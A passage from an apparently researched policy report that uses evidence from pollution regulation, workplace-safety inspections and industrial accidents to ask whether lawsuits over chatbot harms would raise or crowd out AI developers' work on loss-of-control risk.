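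The prediction of no change is approximate. A firm that has paid a penalty has less left to lose, so preventing a catastrophe is worth less to the firm. For the $800 billion firm in the example, paying a $2.035 billion judgment would reduce the value of the safety measure from $800 million to about $798 million. The effect could be much larger at a small startup. By contrast, a law that slowed every developer equally might reduce the pressure to race and lead to more work on catastrophic risk.

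If the work doesn't change, that result alone can't show which rival explanation is correct. The last column of the table lists other changes that would help tell them apart.

| Explanation | Why unpoliced work is low | Effect of a new law on a different risk | What should raise the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Policed work takes scarce staff, attention or money | Work falls | Less enforcement pressure on the other risk |
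| Capped losses | The firm can't lose more than it is worth | No change | More of the firm's own money at stake |
| Harm to outsiders | Victims can't make the firm pay | No change | Claims that victims can trace and enforce |
| Competition | A firm that slows down alone loses ground | No change | An agreement that rivals will slow down together |
| Discounting and short horizons | The harm would come after today's managers have left | No change | Signs that the danger is close |
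| Doubt | Managers question the risk or the remedy | No change | Evidence that the risk is real and the work helps |

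## Evidence that enforcing one rule reduces effort elsewhere

Pollution law offers the closest existing test to the one a new chatbot law would provide. The federal Toxic Release Inventory requires large American factories to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, many of which the main water-pollution laws don't cover. When an authority tightens the rules on one kind of pollution, researchers can use these reports to check what the same factories do about another.

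### California's carbon cap

In 2013 California began to limit greenhouse gases from plants that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Each plant gets a yearly allowance, which shrinks over time, and has to buy the difference from others if it emits more. The limits on toxic chemicals did not change.

Lee and Kaul (2025), in *Robbing Peter to Pay Paul*, compared Californian plants under the cap with plants in other states, matched on characteristics including industry, size and past toxic emissions. The sample covered 1,100 plants from 2010 to 2018. Before the cap, toxic emissions in the two groups moved together. Afterwards, a cap of average strictness was associated with a rise of about 34 percent in toxic emissions at the Californian plants, relative to the others. The estimates ranged from 27 to 78 percent when Lee and Kaul varied the matching, the exclusions and the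 measure of plant size.

The likely cause is that treating toxic waste emits greenhouse gases. Many factories burn their waste, or treat it with chemicals or bacteria, before they release what remains, and at the plants in the sample this treatment accounted for 15 percent of greenhouse emissions on average. Suppose that treating a batch of waste costs a firm $10,000 and emits 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that the goodwill it earns from neighbours and investors is worth $12,000, so the firm treats the waste. If carbon allowances then cost $15 a tonne, treatment costs $13,000, and the firm stops. In the two-risk model this is a positive $k$, because work on one harm makes work on the other more expensive.

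Several details fit this explanation. After 2013 the plants under the cap produced slightly less toxic waste but released more of it. They treated less waste inside California, while the amount they sent to other states for treatment didn't change. Toxic emissions rose most at the plants that had cut the most greenhouse gas from waste treatment. Toxic emissions fell at plants that had already redesigned their production to create less toxic waste, and so had less to gain by cutting treatment.

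Lee and Kaul found no drop in inspections or penalties by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at these plants, which suggests that the firms, rather than the regulators, lost interest in toxic waste.

The fall in waste treatment is the weakest part of this evidence. It is statistically clear if the analysis allows for related results among plants in the same state, but it could easily be chance if the analysis instead allows for related results within each plant or each owner. The rise in toxic emissions holds up better under the same checks. A carbon price also differs from an investigation because it raises the cost of one activity, whereas a subpoena takes up people's time.

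Other pollutants fell under the same cap. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng estimate that the cap cut fine particles and nitrogen oxides from industrial plants by 3 to 9 percent a year between 2012 and 2017, along with greenhouse gases. Plants that burn less fuel emit less of all these, so here $k$ was probably negative. *California's GHG cap and trade program and the equity of air toxic* (2024) finds that Californians' exposure to toxic air pollution was better with the cap than it would have been without it. Toxic releases could still have risen at the capped plants, because exposure also depends on where the wind carries a chemical and on sources outside the programme. But the rise may have done less harm than its size suggests.

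One of Lee and Kaul's results doesn't fit the cost explanation. Among Californian plants too small for the cap, toxic emissions rose much more at those whose owners had another plant under the cap than at the rest. The small plants paid nothing for carbon, so waste treatment had not become more expensive for them. Lee and Kaul conclude that head offices decided to do less about toxic waste everywhere. They also suggest that firms may expect praise for lower greenhouse emissions to soften criticism of higher toxic ones. An AI company that has visibly improved its protections for teenagers might similarly hope to be criticized less for doing little to prevent loss of control.

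### From the air to the water

The Clean Air Act provides a second test. If a single air monitor in a county shows too much pollution, the whole county fails the federal standard, and the state has to tighten the rules for local plants. Using the register of toxic releases, Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, found that those plants then increased their releases to water by 105 percent.

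Gibson's 2016 version of the paper, which sets out the method, covers 1992 to 2014 and focuses on particles. Air emissions fell only at plants within about a kilometre of a monitor whose readings had exceeded the standard, presumably because states concentrated on the plants most likely to affect those readings. Gibson therefore counted only these plants as regulated, and found that their air emissions fell by 38 percent.

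Part of the shift to water is physical. A scrubber cleans exhaust gas by spraying it with water and chemicals, which leaves the plant with dirty liquid to get rid of. Gibson mentions a power plant that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality and then dumped the liquid into the Allegheny River.

On Gibson's estimates, water releases roughly double but rise by fewer pounds than air releases fall, because plants in the register release about six times as much to the air as to water. By those estimates, a plant that released 600 pounds to the air and 100 to water would cut its air releases by 228 pounds and raise its water releases by 105, so its total releases would fall by 123 pounds.

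Greenstone also studied this question in 2003, using data on the iron and steel industry from 1987 to 1997. He found that plants in counties that failed the standards cut their releases to water and land by about as much as their releases to air. By contrast, Gibson estimates a 219 percent increase in releases to water for primary metals, the broader group that includes iron and steel.

Gibson traces the difference to method. Earlier researchers counted every plant in a failing county as regulated, though most were too far from the monitor for the state to target. They also measured year-to-year changes. A plant that installs a filter cuts its emissions sharply once and then stays at the new level, so averaging the change over many years makes the filter's effect look close to zero. When Gibson applied these methods to the newer data, even the fall in air emissions shrank to between 1 and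 8 percent. Greenstone's data also span a change in reporting rules that made total reported pollution jump sixfold between 1990 and 1991, and Gibson avoids this problem by starting later.

This explains well how Greenstone could have missed a real shift, but it also means Gibson's result depends on the small group of plants next to failing monitors. The increase in water pollution is no longer statistically significant with some other cut-off distances. Firms also usually estimate their releases from engineering models instead of measuring them. Some movement from air to water seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

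### Sister plants and competitors

Gibson also looked at plants in counties that met the standard, where the state had no reason to tighten regulation. Air emissions rose by 11 percent at the plants whose owner also had a regulated plant elsewhere.

That can add up to a lot of pollution, because a typical firm has many more unregulated plants than regulated ones. In the 2016 version, where the estimate was 13 percent, Gibson calculated the effect for an average firm. Its 1.4 regulated plants cut emissions by a total of 4,772 pounds, but its 21 other plants added 2,740 pounds, offsetting 57 percent of the cut. With the published estimate of 11 percent, the added emissions would offset about half of the cut.

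The firms seem mostly to have moved production. *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation* (Curtis, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses confidential census data to follow plants for twenty years after the Clean Air Act of 1970. Employment at regulated plants fell by 26 percent relative to unregulated ones, and their owners expanded elsewhere. In an economic model fitted to these data, about 40 percent of this relative fall came from growth in unregulated places rather than decline in regulated ones. Even so, Curtis and colleagues estimate that the law saved about 10,500 lives a year.

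Other rules have had similar effects. *Intrafirm Leakage* (2020) finds that under the American ozone rules, firms offset all of the pollution cuts at their regulated plants, partly by moving plants out of regulated areas. In *Intra-firm pollution leakage and redistribution of pollution exposure*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for pollution moving between plants with the same owner under a Chinese energy-saving programme that covered a thousand large firms.

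These results don't show that enforcement reduces effort on safety, because a factory that makes more steel pollutes more even if its pollution-control staff work as hard as before. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer that moves a training run to a country with weaker rules, which could raise the risk without taking any engineers off loss-of-control work.

Enforcement can also move pollution from one company to another. Evans and colleagues found that fining a water polluter improved the behaviour of other plants in the state (see the section on the two-risk model). But plants in the same industry in nearby states polluted more, which cancelled about half of the improvement. In an earlier version of the paper, the estimate was up to 70 percent. They attribute this to competition. A plant under pressure from its regulator produces less, so rivals elsewhere can sell more, and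 they pollute more as a result.

The two effects in this result can also oppose each other within a single state. A fine makes rivals there more careful, but it also gives them a chance to win customers. Evans and colleagues found that the first effect was stronger in their data. State borders matter less for AI companies, since an attorney general can sue any developer whose chatbot local teenagers use. All the large American developers are therefore in roughly the position of plants in the same state, so a suit against one should mostly make the others more careful about chatbots. Whether it would affect their work on loss of control is a separate question.

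### Plants that share a compliance budget

Firms whose plants share compliance staff and money offer a closer parallel to an engineer moving from work on loss of control to work on chatbots. Between 2005 and 2017, American plants were more likely to violate the Clean Air Act after regulators penalised another plant with the same owner, industry and state. Plants with other owners showed no significant change. The pattern doesn't seem to come from regulators shifting their attention or firms moving production, and the most likely explanation is that owners sent scarce compliance resources to the penalised plant.

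The effect appeared only at privately held firms and at plants that lacked the resources to invest in preventing pollution. The two-risk model would predict this because its budget is capped.

The finding is only partly reassuring, because the leading AI developers have plenty of money but may still be short of specialists. A factory owner can usually hire an environmental consultant, but an AI developer's rivals may already employ most of the people it needs.

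Liu tested for the same kind of competition between two programmes within individual plants. The data covered 5,849 facilities subject to both the Clean Air Act and the federal law on hazardous waste from 2001 to 2010. The average plant complied with its air rules for 10.7 months of the year. Each waste inspection in the previous year was associated with about 0.05 fewer months of compliance, or a day and a half. The threat of an inspection seemed to matter more than the inspection itself. A rise of ten percentage points in the predicted chance of a waste inspection was associated with about eight fewer days of compliance with the air rules, while the same rise in the chance of an air inspection was associated with about nine more.

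If that comparison is right, the loss from enforcing the other programme was almost as large as the gain from enforcing the air rules. But the figures for predicted inspections are much larger than those for actual ones, and they depend on how well Liu's model estimates what plants expected.

Poor management could also explain the whole pattern. A badly run plant is likely to break air rules and to attract waste inspectors, even if neither causes the other. Liu's results give some reason to suspect this, because plants that had more air inspections in one year complied slightly less with the air rules in the next. Liu suggests that regulators chose to inspect the worst plants. Few plants changed much, since 54 percent met the rules throughout the ten years and 25 percent never did.

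In the published version of the study, from 2013, Liu dealt with part of this problem by controlling for lasting differences between plants, so a plant that was always badly run could no longer produce the result by itself. Compliance with air rules still fell when waste penalties rose, and also when inspectors visited other plants more often. The second finding is more persuasive because visits to other plants aren't a reaction to the plant's own record.

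Liu's earlier study of plants in Michigan found the opposite, with more air inspections going with better compliance with the waste rules. The two-risk model can't explain both results with one value of $k$, because in the model the two kinds of work either compete in both directions or help each other in both.

Michigan's plants may differ from the rest of the country's. The records also differ, because plants report their own compliance with the air rules every month, while the waste programme records compliance only when an inspector visits. The Michigan study therefore covers only the plants and years that inspectors chose. The national study also has better statistical controls. For these reasons it deserves more weight, but a result that changes sign between two datasets is a poor basis for predicting what an AI company would do.

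### Days when nobody measures the air

The EPA lets many of its air monitors run only one day in six and publishes the schedule a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to measure pollution around 1,193 of these monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013, and found that it was 1.6 percent higher on days when the monitors were off. The gap was more than 7 percent after months in which the county had exceeded the legal limit.

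The schedule is almost certainly the cause. Nothing in the weather or the economy follows a six-day cycle, and Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day. When the EPA retired a monitor, the gap around it disappeared, even though the six-day schedule continued elsewhere.

Local governments seem to have helped reduce pollution on days when the monitors were running. They issue public warnings when pollution is bad, asking people to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That difference accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so other people must have been reducing pollution on those days too.

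Cities made a brief effort on monitoring days and left the other days as they would have been anyway. Zou used retired monitors to test whether polluters had instead been moving their dirtiest work to unmonitored days. If they had, then after a monitor closed, the air should have become dirtier on the old monitoring days and cleaner on the others. It became dirtier on the old monitoring days, but the other days hardly changed.

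The dirty air on unmonitored days was what this report calls baseline neglect, and monitoring did not crowd out any effort on those days. Someone who saw only the gap between monitored and unmonitored days could easily have concluded that it did, and an outsider could make the same mistake when reading an AI developer's staff list.

With monitoring one day in three, the gap was less than 0.3 percent, which could have been chance. More frequent checks may therefore remove most of this behaviour without constant monitoring. But this is more useful for risks that an authority can already measure than for a model running inside a company that no agency can inspect.

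### When a fine replaces a duty

A penalty may also change how people feel about the work. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for twenty weeks. After four weeks, six centres began charging a small fine to parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late. Late collections at those centres roughly doubled and stayed at that level even after the centres dropped the fine. The four centres without a fine had no such increase.

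The usual interpretation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned lateness into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered a less psychological explanation. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late. Once it was introduced, they learned that the worst the centre would do was charge them a few dollars.

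Later research suggests that reactions like this are common but not universal. Bowles and Polania-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, surveyed fifty experiments and found that incentives often weakened people's willingness to act for others' benefit, and less often strengthened it. Most of this evidence comes from individuals, who make their own decisions and pay any costs themselves.

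There is less evidence about organisations, and it is mixed. In Norway, some hospitals could fine local care services that were slow to take patients who were ready to leave. Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues (2010), in *Does Monetary Punishment Crowd Out Pro-Social Motivation?*, found that patients stayed in hospital longer where the fines applied. By contrast, the American paper mills described earlier broke their limits less often after a regulator fined one of them. A mill's managers have to explain a fine to their superiors, which makes it harder to treat the fine as an ordinary price. The care services were also public bodies, whose staff may have started with a stronger sense of duty that fines could weaken.

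In all these cases, the behaviour that changed was the one being penalised. A chatbot lawsuit could weaken work on loss of control in this way only if people applied what they learned from one risk to the other. A researcher who has watched lawyers decide how much protection for teenagers is enough might conclude that the company now does only what the law requires, and put less effort into work that the law doesn't require. In the two-risk model, this would lower $v_b$, so the work could shrink even if the two risks shared no staff or money.

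That is possible, but none of these experiments tested it. The closest evidence is from the small Californian plants, which let their toxic emissions rise when the state put a price on something else at another of the company's plants. But Lee and Kaul had data on emissions, not on what anyone at the company felt. The numbers would have been the same if head office had wanted the same waste procedures at all its plants.

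### Weak enforcers and absent ones

Most of the harms that firms neglected in these studies were still subject to some kind of enforcement. The plants that fell behind on air pollution while regulators were busy with their sister plants could still be fined for it, and so could the plants in Liu's study. The Californian plants still had legal limits on their toxic emissions, and they mostly cut back treatment that went beyond those limits. The water pollution in Gibson's study is perhaps the closest to an unpoliced risk, because the register for those years covers 689 chemicals, while the federal list of priority water pollutants has 126.

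Crowding out may be worse where there is no enforcer. Lee and Kaul found some support for this, as toxic emissions rose less at plants that the EPA had penalised before 2013 than at other plants. But the difference could be due to chance when the analysis allows for related results within each plant or owner.

A firmer result is that the increase came almost entirely from chemicals that don't build up in living things, while releases of those that do hardly changed. Chemicals that build up are more dangerous and regulators watch them more closely, which may fully explain the difference. Managers may also have been more reluctant to release something that would do lasting damage. These two explanations lead to opposite predictions about work on loss of control of AI. If firms limited the more dangerous releases because regulators were watching, loss-of-control work has no such protection.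 If they did so because the harm was worse, a catastrophic risk might be among the last things a developer neglects.

There may also be less voluntary work to crowd out, since a firm that faces no penalty for a harm may already be doing very little about it. The Californian plants had a lot to cut because they had been treating large amounts of waste that they didn't have to treat.

A company also gets quick feedback on routine pollution, but not on catastrophic risk. A plant that stops treating its waste has to report higher releases the next year, and neighbours and journalists can read the report. If an AI developer takes two people off loss-of-control work, there will probably be no visible effect, even if the work mattered. That could make this work easier to cut than waste treatment was.

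The size of the effects is even harder to apply to AI. In the studies that found the largest effects, reducing one pollutant created another. Cleaning exhaust gas leaves a plant with dirty water, and treating toxic waste gives off carbon dioxide. Protecting teenagers from a chatbot produces no comparable by-product that makes a model harder to control. If protecting teenagers and keeping models under control compete, they compete for people, money or attention, as seems to have happened at Liu's plants and the sister plants. But in both cases, a regulator could enforce the rules that the plants broke.

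## Evidence that enforcement or its threat raises effort elsewhere

Almost no rule covers some factory injuries, so they can be used to test whether enforcement crowds out other safety work. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has detailed standards for machine guards, railings and protective equipment, but none for the strained backs and sore wrists caused by lifting and repetitive work. These exertion injuries are the largest category of injury in American manufacturing. If an inspection makes a plant concentrate on what the inspector can cite, exertion injuries should stay the same or rise afterward.

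Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, compared three models of what a plant does after an inspection. In the "detection/correction" model, the plant fixes only what the inspector cited. In a somewhat broader model, the inspection reminds the plant of its legal duties, so it complies better with every OSHA standard but still does nothing to prevent exertion injuries such as strained backs. The "behavioral shock" model follows Scholz and Gray's idea that managers have limited attention and that a surprising penalty directs it to safety in general. Only this model predicts fewer exertion injuries.

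Mendeloff and Gray linked OSHA's inspection records to confidential injury reports from 16,036 manufacturing plants between 1992 and 1998. They compared plants penalized in the past four years with other plants, using the yearly change in the number of injuries that kept someone off work. They used changes because plants with many injuries attract more inspections, which can make it look as if inspections cause injuries.

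At plants with fewer than 250 workers, a penalty reduced exertion injuries by about 2.6 percent a year, or 10 percent over four years. Injuries from getting caught in machinery or other objects, which OSHA's standards address most directly, fell by only 0.7 percent a year, which could easily have been chance. Overall, injuries closely related to the standards fell by about 7 percent over four years, and less related ones by about 11 percent. That difference could also be chance, so inspections may not work better on injuries outside the standards, but there is no sign that they made those injuries worse.

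When inspectors cited one of these smaller plants over protective equipment, eye abrasions fell by about 24 percent over four years, as the detection/correction model predicts. Exertion injuries at the same plants fell by close to 30 percent, though this estimate is less certain. Goggles don't prevent strained backs, so managers had probably done more than buy them. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?*, repeated the test on manufacturers in Pennsylvania between 1998 and 2005 and again found that penalties affected both kinds of injury.

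Part of the fall in exertion injuries may reflect a change in how injuries were recorded. The 2005 study counted only injuries that caused days away from work, so an employer could lower the count by giving a worker with a sore back a desk job for a week. Across manufacturing, exertion injuries with days away from work fell by 34 percent between 1992 and 1998 while crushing injuries rose by 3 percent, which suggests that many employers were reassigning injured workers in this way. This would bias the study's result only if penalties made employers do it more, and Mendeloff and Gray found weak signs that they did.

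Employers also faced some enforcement over exertion injuries. OSHA sometimes cited them under its "general duty" clause, a much weaker tool than a specific standard, and it proposed a specific standard that Congress blocked in 2001. Some employers may have been preparing for that standard.

Exertion injuries are common, which is their biggest difference from catastrophic AI risk. A manager who starts to pay attention to safety will probably begin with the plant's injury log, and about half the injuries in Mendeloff and Gray's data were exertion injuries. If a lawsuit led an AI developer's executives to take safety more seriously, they would find many complaints about chatbots in the equivalent log, and perhaps nothing about loss of control.

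### How much inspections achieve

Estimates of the overall effect of inspections on injuries vary widely, and the behavioral-shock result would mean little if that effect were close to zero. *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* (Gray and Scholz, 1991) followed 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. Injuries fell by 22 percent in the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty, but inspections without a penalty had no apparent effect.

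The effect then seemed to disappear. Gray and Mendeloff (2004), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, estimated that a penalty reduced injuries by about 15 percent in 1979–85, 8 percent in 1987–91 and 1 percent in 1992–98. The last estimate could be due to chance. None of the several explanations they tested accounted for the decline. The evidence on exertion injuries comes from the 1992–98 period, when only smaller plants still responded.

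The effect was large again from 1998 to 2005, at least in Pennsylvania. In *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections on manufacturing injury*, Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012) found that penalties cut injuries by 19 to 24 percent a year for two years. They found no such effect at workplaces with fewer than 20 employees or more than 250.

Inspectors don't usually choose plants at random, which complicates all these studies, but California chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection by lottery. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the state had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 18 percent, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent.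 The US Department of Labor, in a review under the same title, rates this evidence as only moderate because the researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the lottery and had to pick the comparison group themselves.

The same three researchers later studied a federal inspection lottery in which they did know which workplaces were not selected. It covered 13,251 of the country's most dangerous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, serious injuries fell by about 4 percent at the workplaces OSHA actually inspected, just short of statistical significance. That estimate is probably low, because OSHA inspected about a quarter of the unselected workplaces within three years. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better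 Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel 2023), puts the effect at 9 percent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years.

*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled twelve studies from North America and Europe and found a 25 percent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. But the results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any one setting. The two newest studies alone showed an 11 percent lower risk.

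These totals are evidence about crowding out, even though most of the studies didn't separate injuries by type. OSHA's standards probably apply to only a minority of injuries. Suppose they cover 40 of the 100 injuries at a workplace, and that an inspection cuts the total to 91. If the 60 uncovered injuries had risen by 5 percent, to 63, the covered ones would have had to fall by 30 percent, from 40 to 28. That is much more than the 7 percent Mendeloff and Gray found, so any crowding out inside these workplaces was probably small.

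### Doing more than the law requires

Enforcement also leads paper mills that are already well within the law to pollute less. Shimshack and Ward (2008) followed 251 mills in 28 states from 1990 to 2004. The average mill released less than 40 percent of the oxygen-consuming matter that its permit allowed, and about 30 percent of the suspended solids. After a state fined one mill, the others in that state cut their releases by about 7 percent in the next year, and most of that reduction came from mills that were not breaking any limit.

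Mills have a reason to do this because they can't control their wastewater exactly. The bacteria that treat the water are sensitive to temperature and acidity, and the treatment ponds are often outdoors. About half the violations of the oxygen limit came from mills that typically released less than half of what they were allowed.

After the state fines a neighbour, the mill also expects the state to punish more of these accidents. Suppose a fine is $100,000, and more careful maintenance would cut the chance of an accidental violation from 2 percent a month to 1 percent. If the mill thinks the state fines one violation in ten, the maintenance saves it $100 a month on average. If it comes to think the state fines one in four, the maintenance saves it $250. Maintenance that costs $200 a month is then worth doing, even at a mill that has never broken its limit.

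This explains extra effort on the pollutant the mill might be fined for. Effort on a different pollutant rises only if the two share a control, such as bacteria that remove both. Shimshack and Ward tested this by estimating each mill's risk of accidentally exceeding each limit. After a fine in the state, the mills most at risk of exceeding the limit on oxygen-consuming matter made the largest cuts in both that matter and solids. A mill's risk of exceeding the solids limit didn't predict the size of either cut. The fall in solids therefore seems to have been partly a side effect of work on oxygen-consuming matter.

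Both pollutants had legal limits, so this is not direct evidence about an unpoliced risk. But the bacteria would remove the solids even if no permit limited them. In the two-risk model, this side effect is a negative $k$. It is the most dependable way for enforcement to help with an unpoliced risk, because it works even if nobody at the firm knows about that risk.

A chatbot's behavior is also hard to control exactly, so a developer that fears lawsuits over self-harm may aim for far fewer bad conversations than any court would demand. The extra effort helps prevent loss of control if it goes into monitoring that covers both risks, but it worsens crowding out if it requires more engineers.

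### Acting before a law arrives

A firm may also work on an unregulated risk to keep it unregulated. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out this theory in 2000. Environmental groups will campaign for a new law only if it would achieve enough to justify the money and effort. Suppose a group values a law's benefits at $10 million and a campaign would cost $4 million. If firms voluntarily deliver $7 million of those benefits, the law would add only $3 million, and the campaign is no longer worth its cost. The firms gain if their voluntary measures cost them less than the law would have.

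Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tested this theory and several others on the 33/50 programme, which the EPA began in 1991. The agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from their 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It couldn't enforce these targets. Of the 10,167 companies it eventually invited, 1,294 joined, but they included many of the largest polluters and accounted for 59 percent of the releases in 1990.

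In a sample of just over 300 manufacturers, companies operating in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were more likely to join and polluted less. This fits the theory, since a campaign for a new law is a more serious threat where environmental groups are strong. However, managers who live among environmentalists may simply share their views.

A company that had faced an enforcement action under the Clean Air Act in 1989 or 1990 was also about 12 percentage points more likely to join the voluntary program. The EPA had announced that members would get no special treatment, but by 1995 membership had reduced inspections of a company's plants by an estimated 26 to 37 percent, and the chance of an enforcement action by 44 percent. Companies that expected scrutiny from the regulator seem to have joined partly to reduce it.

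Researchers disagree about whether the programme reduced pollution. Innes and Sam estimate that joining cut a company's releases by more than 45 percent of their earlier level, mostly in the first year. Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the apparent effect vanishes after allowing for the general trend over time. Innes and Sam allowed for that trend, used a broader range of manufacturers, and still found a large effect. But companies that were about to cut their pollution anyway had the most to gain by joining, and statistical methods rarely correct for that completely.

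The reward for joining depended on the same agency running the programme and overseeing Clean Air Act inspections. An attorney general suing over harm to teenagers has little reason to go easier on a developer for its good work on loss of control. Lighter inspection can also reduce effort on whatever the inspectors used to check. Releases of other toxic chemicals fell by 25 percent between 1990 and 1996, so there was no obvious shift toward them, but they might have fallen further without the programme.

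Innes and Sam note the theory that a company that can cut pollution at low cost can do so early to encourage strict standards, which then hurt its rivals more. An AI developer that is ahead on safety might likewise do safety work that no law requires and lobby to make it mandatory for everyone. That would increase work on a risk that no agency polices, but only at the developers that were already best at it.

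### Risks that regulators don't yet understand

The 33/50 programme was an easy case for this kind of threat. It covered 17 named chemicals, and companies already had to report their releases every year. An environmental group could see whether a company had cut its benzene releases, and a legislator could write a rule about them. Back strain was also a familiar problem, even though OSHA had no standard for it.

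Loss of control during internal use is much harder to observe. If campaigners and legislators can't tell good control work from bad, a developer can forestall a law with visible measures, such as a published policy or a large donation to outside research. The threat of regulation would then increase visible safety work but could reduce the rest, because the people who write a convincing policy are often the ones who would otherwise test models.

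Fear of the law that might follow an AI disaster could give a developer a reason to prevent the disaster itself, not just publish a policy. A developer can estimate the cost of a rule about benzene, but nobody can estimate the cost of a law passed by a frightened legislature, which might ban large training runs altogether. However, such a law would come only after a disaster, so the same long delay and low probability weaken the threat.

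None of the studies above covers a hazard that regulators couldn't describe or measure. So it is only a theory that the threat of future rules would increase work on such a hazard, and that theory predicts a weaker response where outsiders can't see the work.

### What decides whether effort rises or falls

*Shared controls* have the clearest influence. The mills' bacteria removed two pollutants at once, while the scrubbers that Gibson describes moved pollution from air to water. For any legal demand on AI, it therefore matters whether the developer will meet it with a shared tool, such as better logs, or with something that works only on the chatbot. Training can also act as a shared control. A reviewer of Mendeloff and Gray's paper suggested that employers may have aimed only at the hazards in OSHA's standards, but used measures broad enough to reduce other injuries too.

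*Slack resources* let a firm respond to a penalty without taking people from other work. Among privately held firms with sister plants, those without spare money let performance decline at the other plants. Very small companies seem to have a similar problem. Schubert and colleagues report that after inspections, repeat violations became more common at companies with up to 20 employees and less common at those with 250 or more.

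But the broad improvement that Mendeloff and Gray found also did not extend to plants with more than 250 workers. There, penalties in general had no measurable effect on any type of injury, but citations over protective equipment reduced caught-in injuries and harmful exposures, which such equipment can prevent. This looks like detection/correction, perhaps because large plants have separate people for separate hazards and a penalty leads only one of them to fix a problem. The leading AI developers are organised more like large plants, which is probably the best reason to doubt that a chatbot lawsuit will make them more careful about other risks too.

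*Ownership* can raise or lower effort elsewhere, depending on whether the same enforcer can reach the other activity. A manager who runs a whole plant may improve all of it after a fine. But Raghunandan and Ruchti (2024), in *The impact of information frictions within regulators*, found that when OSHA caught a company with sites in several states violating workplace safety rules in one of them, the company went on to commit fewer violations there and more in other states. A violation in one state didn't prompt OSHA's offices elsewhere to inspect, and fines were lower when the next violation was in another state.

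This contrasts with the mills, where a fine improved the behaviour of other companies under the same regulator. Managers seem to learn both where enforcement is strong and where it is weak. A developer's executives know that an attorney general can subpoena records about a chatbot but can't inspect a model in internal use, so they may draw quite a narrow lesson from a lawsuit.

Penalties that reach senior managers are more likely to change a firm's general attitude to safety. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of the studies cited here recorded who at the firm dealt with the penalty. Gray and Scholz found that inspections without penalties had no effect, and a review by Schubert and colleagues reports that high penalties worked where low ones didn't. Two of the studies they reviewed also found that inspections led to more safety measures when a consultation with managers followed.

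Publicity may have a similar effect. OSHA began issuing press releases about penalties above roughly $40,000, and the American Economic Association reports research in which one release led to 73 percent fewer violations at other companies within about three miles. But these were violations of existing rules, so the result does not show whether publicity improves work that no rule requires.

Enforcement may raise effort on other risks less at a large AI developer than in a small factory. In a small factory, the manager who opens the letter from OSHA may also decide how workers lift boxes. A $2 billion claim will certainly reach OpenAI's chief executive, but the chief executive of a large developer can give the lawsuit to the lawyers and the chatbot team, and the people working on loss of control may notice no difference.

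## Industrial accidents and failures where no agency policed the hazard

If enforcing one rule took money or people away from work on another hazard, the company's records are the most likely place to find evidence of it. Accident investigators can read those records, including managers' email, and learn about the managers' reasoning, which statistical studies of inspections can't show.

### BP's Texas City refinery

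On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit that makes ingredients for gasoline. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any, while faulty instruments failed to show the rising level. The tower overflowed into a "blowdown drum", a vessel that catches emergency releases, and the liquid shot out of the drum's open stack. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The blowdown system dated from the 1950s. The owners replaced the drum and stack in 1997 but never connected them to a flare, which would have burned the vapour off safely.

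The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates industrial accidents but can't fine anyone. It reviewed more than 30,000 documents for its report *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The report distinguishes personal safety, which means preventing falls and similar injuries, from process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases.

Both were policed on paper. OSHA's process-safety standard, in place since 1992, covered this unit, but the agency had made only one planned process-safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998. Nationwide, the target industries had about 2,800 sites, but between 1995 and March 2005 federal inspectors made only nine planned inspections of the most thorough kind, none of them at a refinery. Inspectors in Britain spent 80 to 150 days a year on each of the country's nine refineries.

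OSHA mostly chose to inspect sites with high injury rates. The rate at Texas City was a third of the industry average, partly because the figure leaves out deaths, so the refinery looked safe. The CSB concluded that this focus on injury rates had reduced OSHA's attention to rare catastrophes. This is a kind of crowding out inside the agency, which must divide a fixed number of inspectors among hazards just as a firm must divide a fixed safety budget.

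BP's managers were also watching injuries. In 2004 the refinery's staff filed 48,000 reports on how safely their colleagues were working, under a programme that rarely covered equipment or management. That July the managers told a senior executive that the injury rate was the "best ever". Leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

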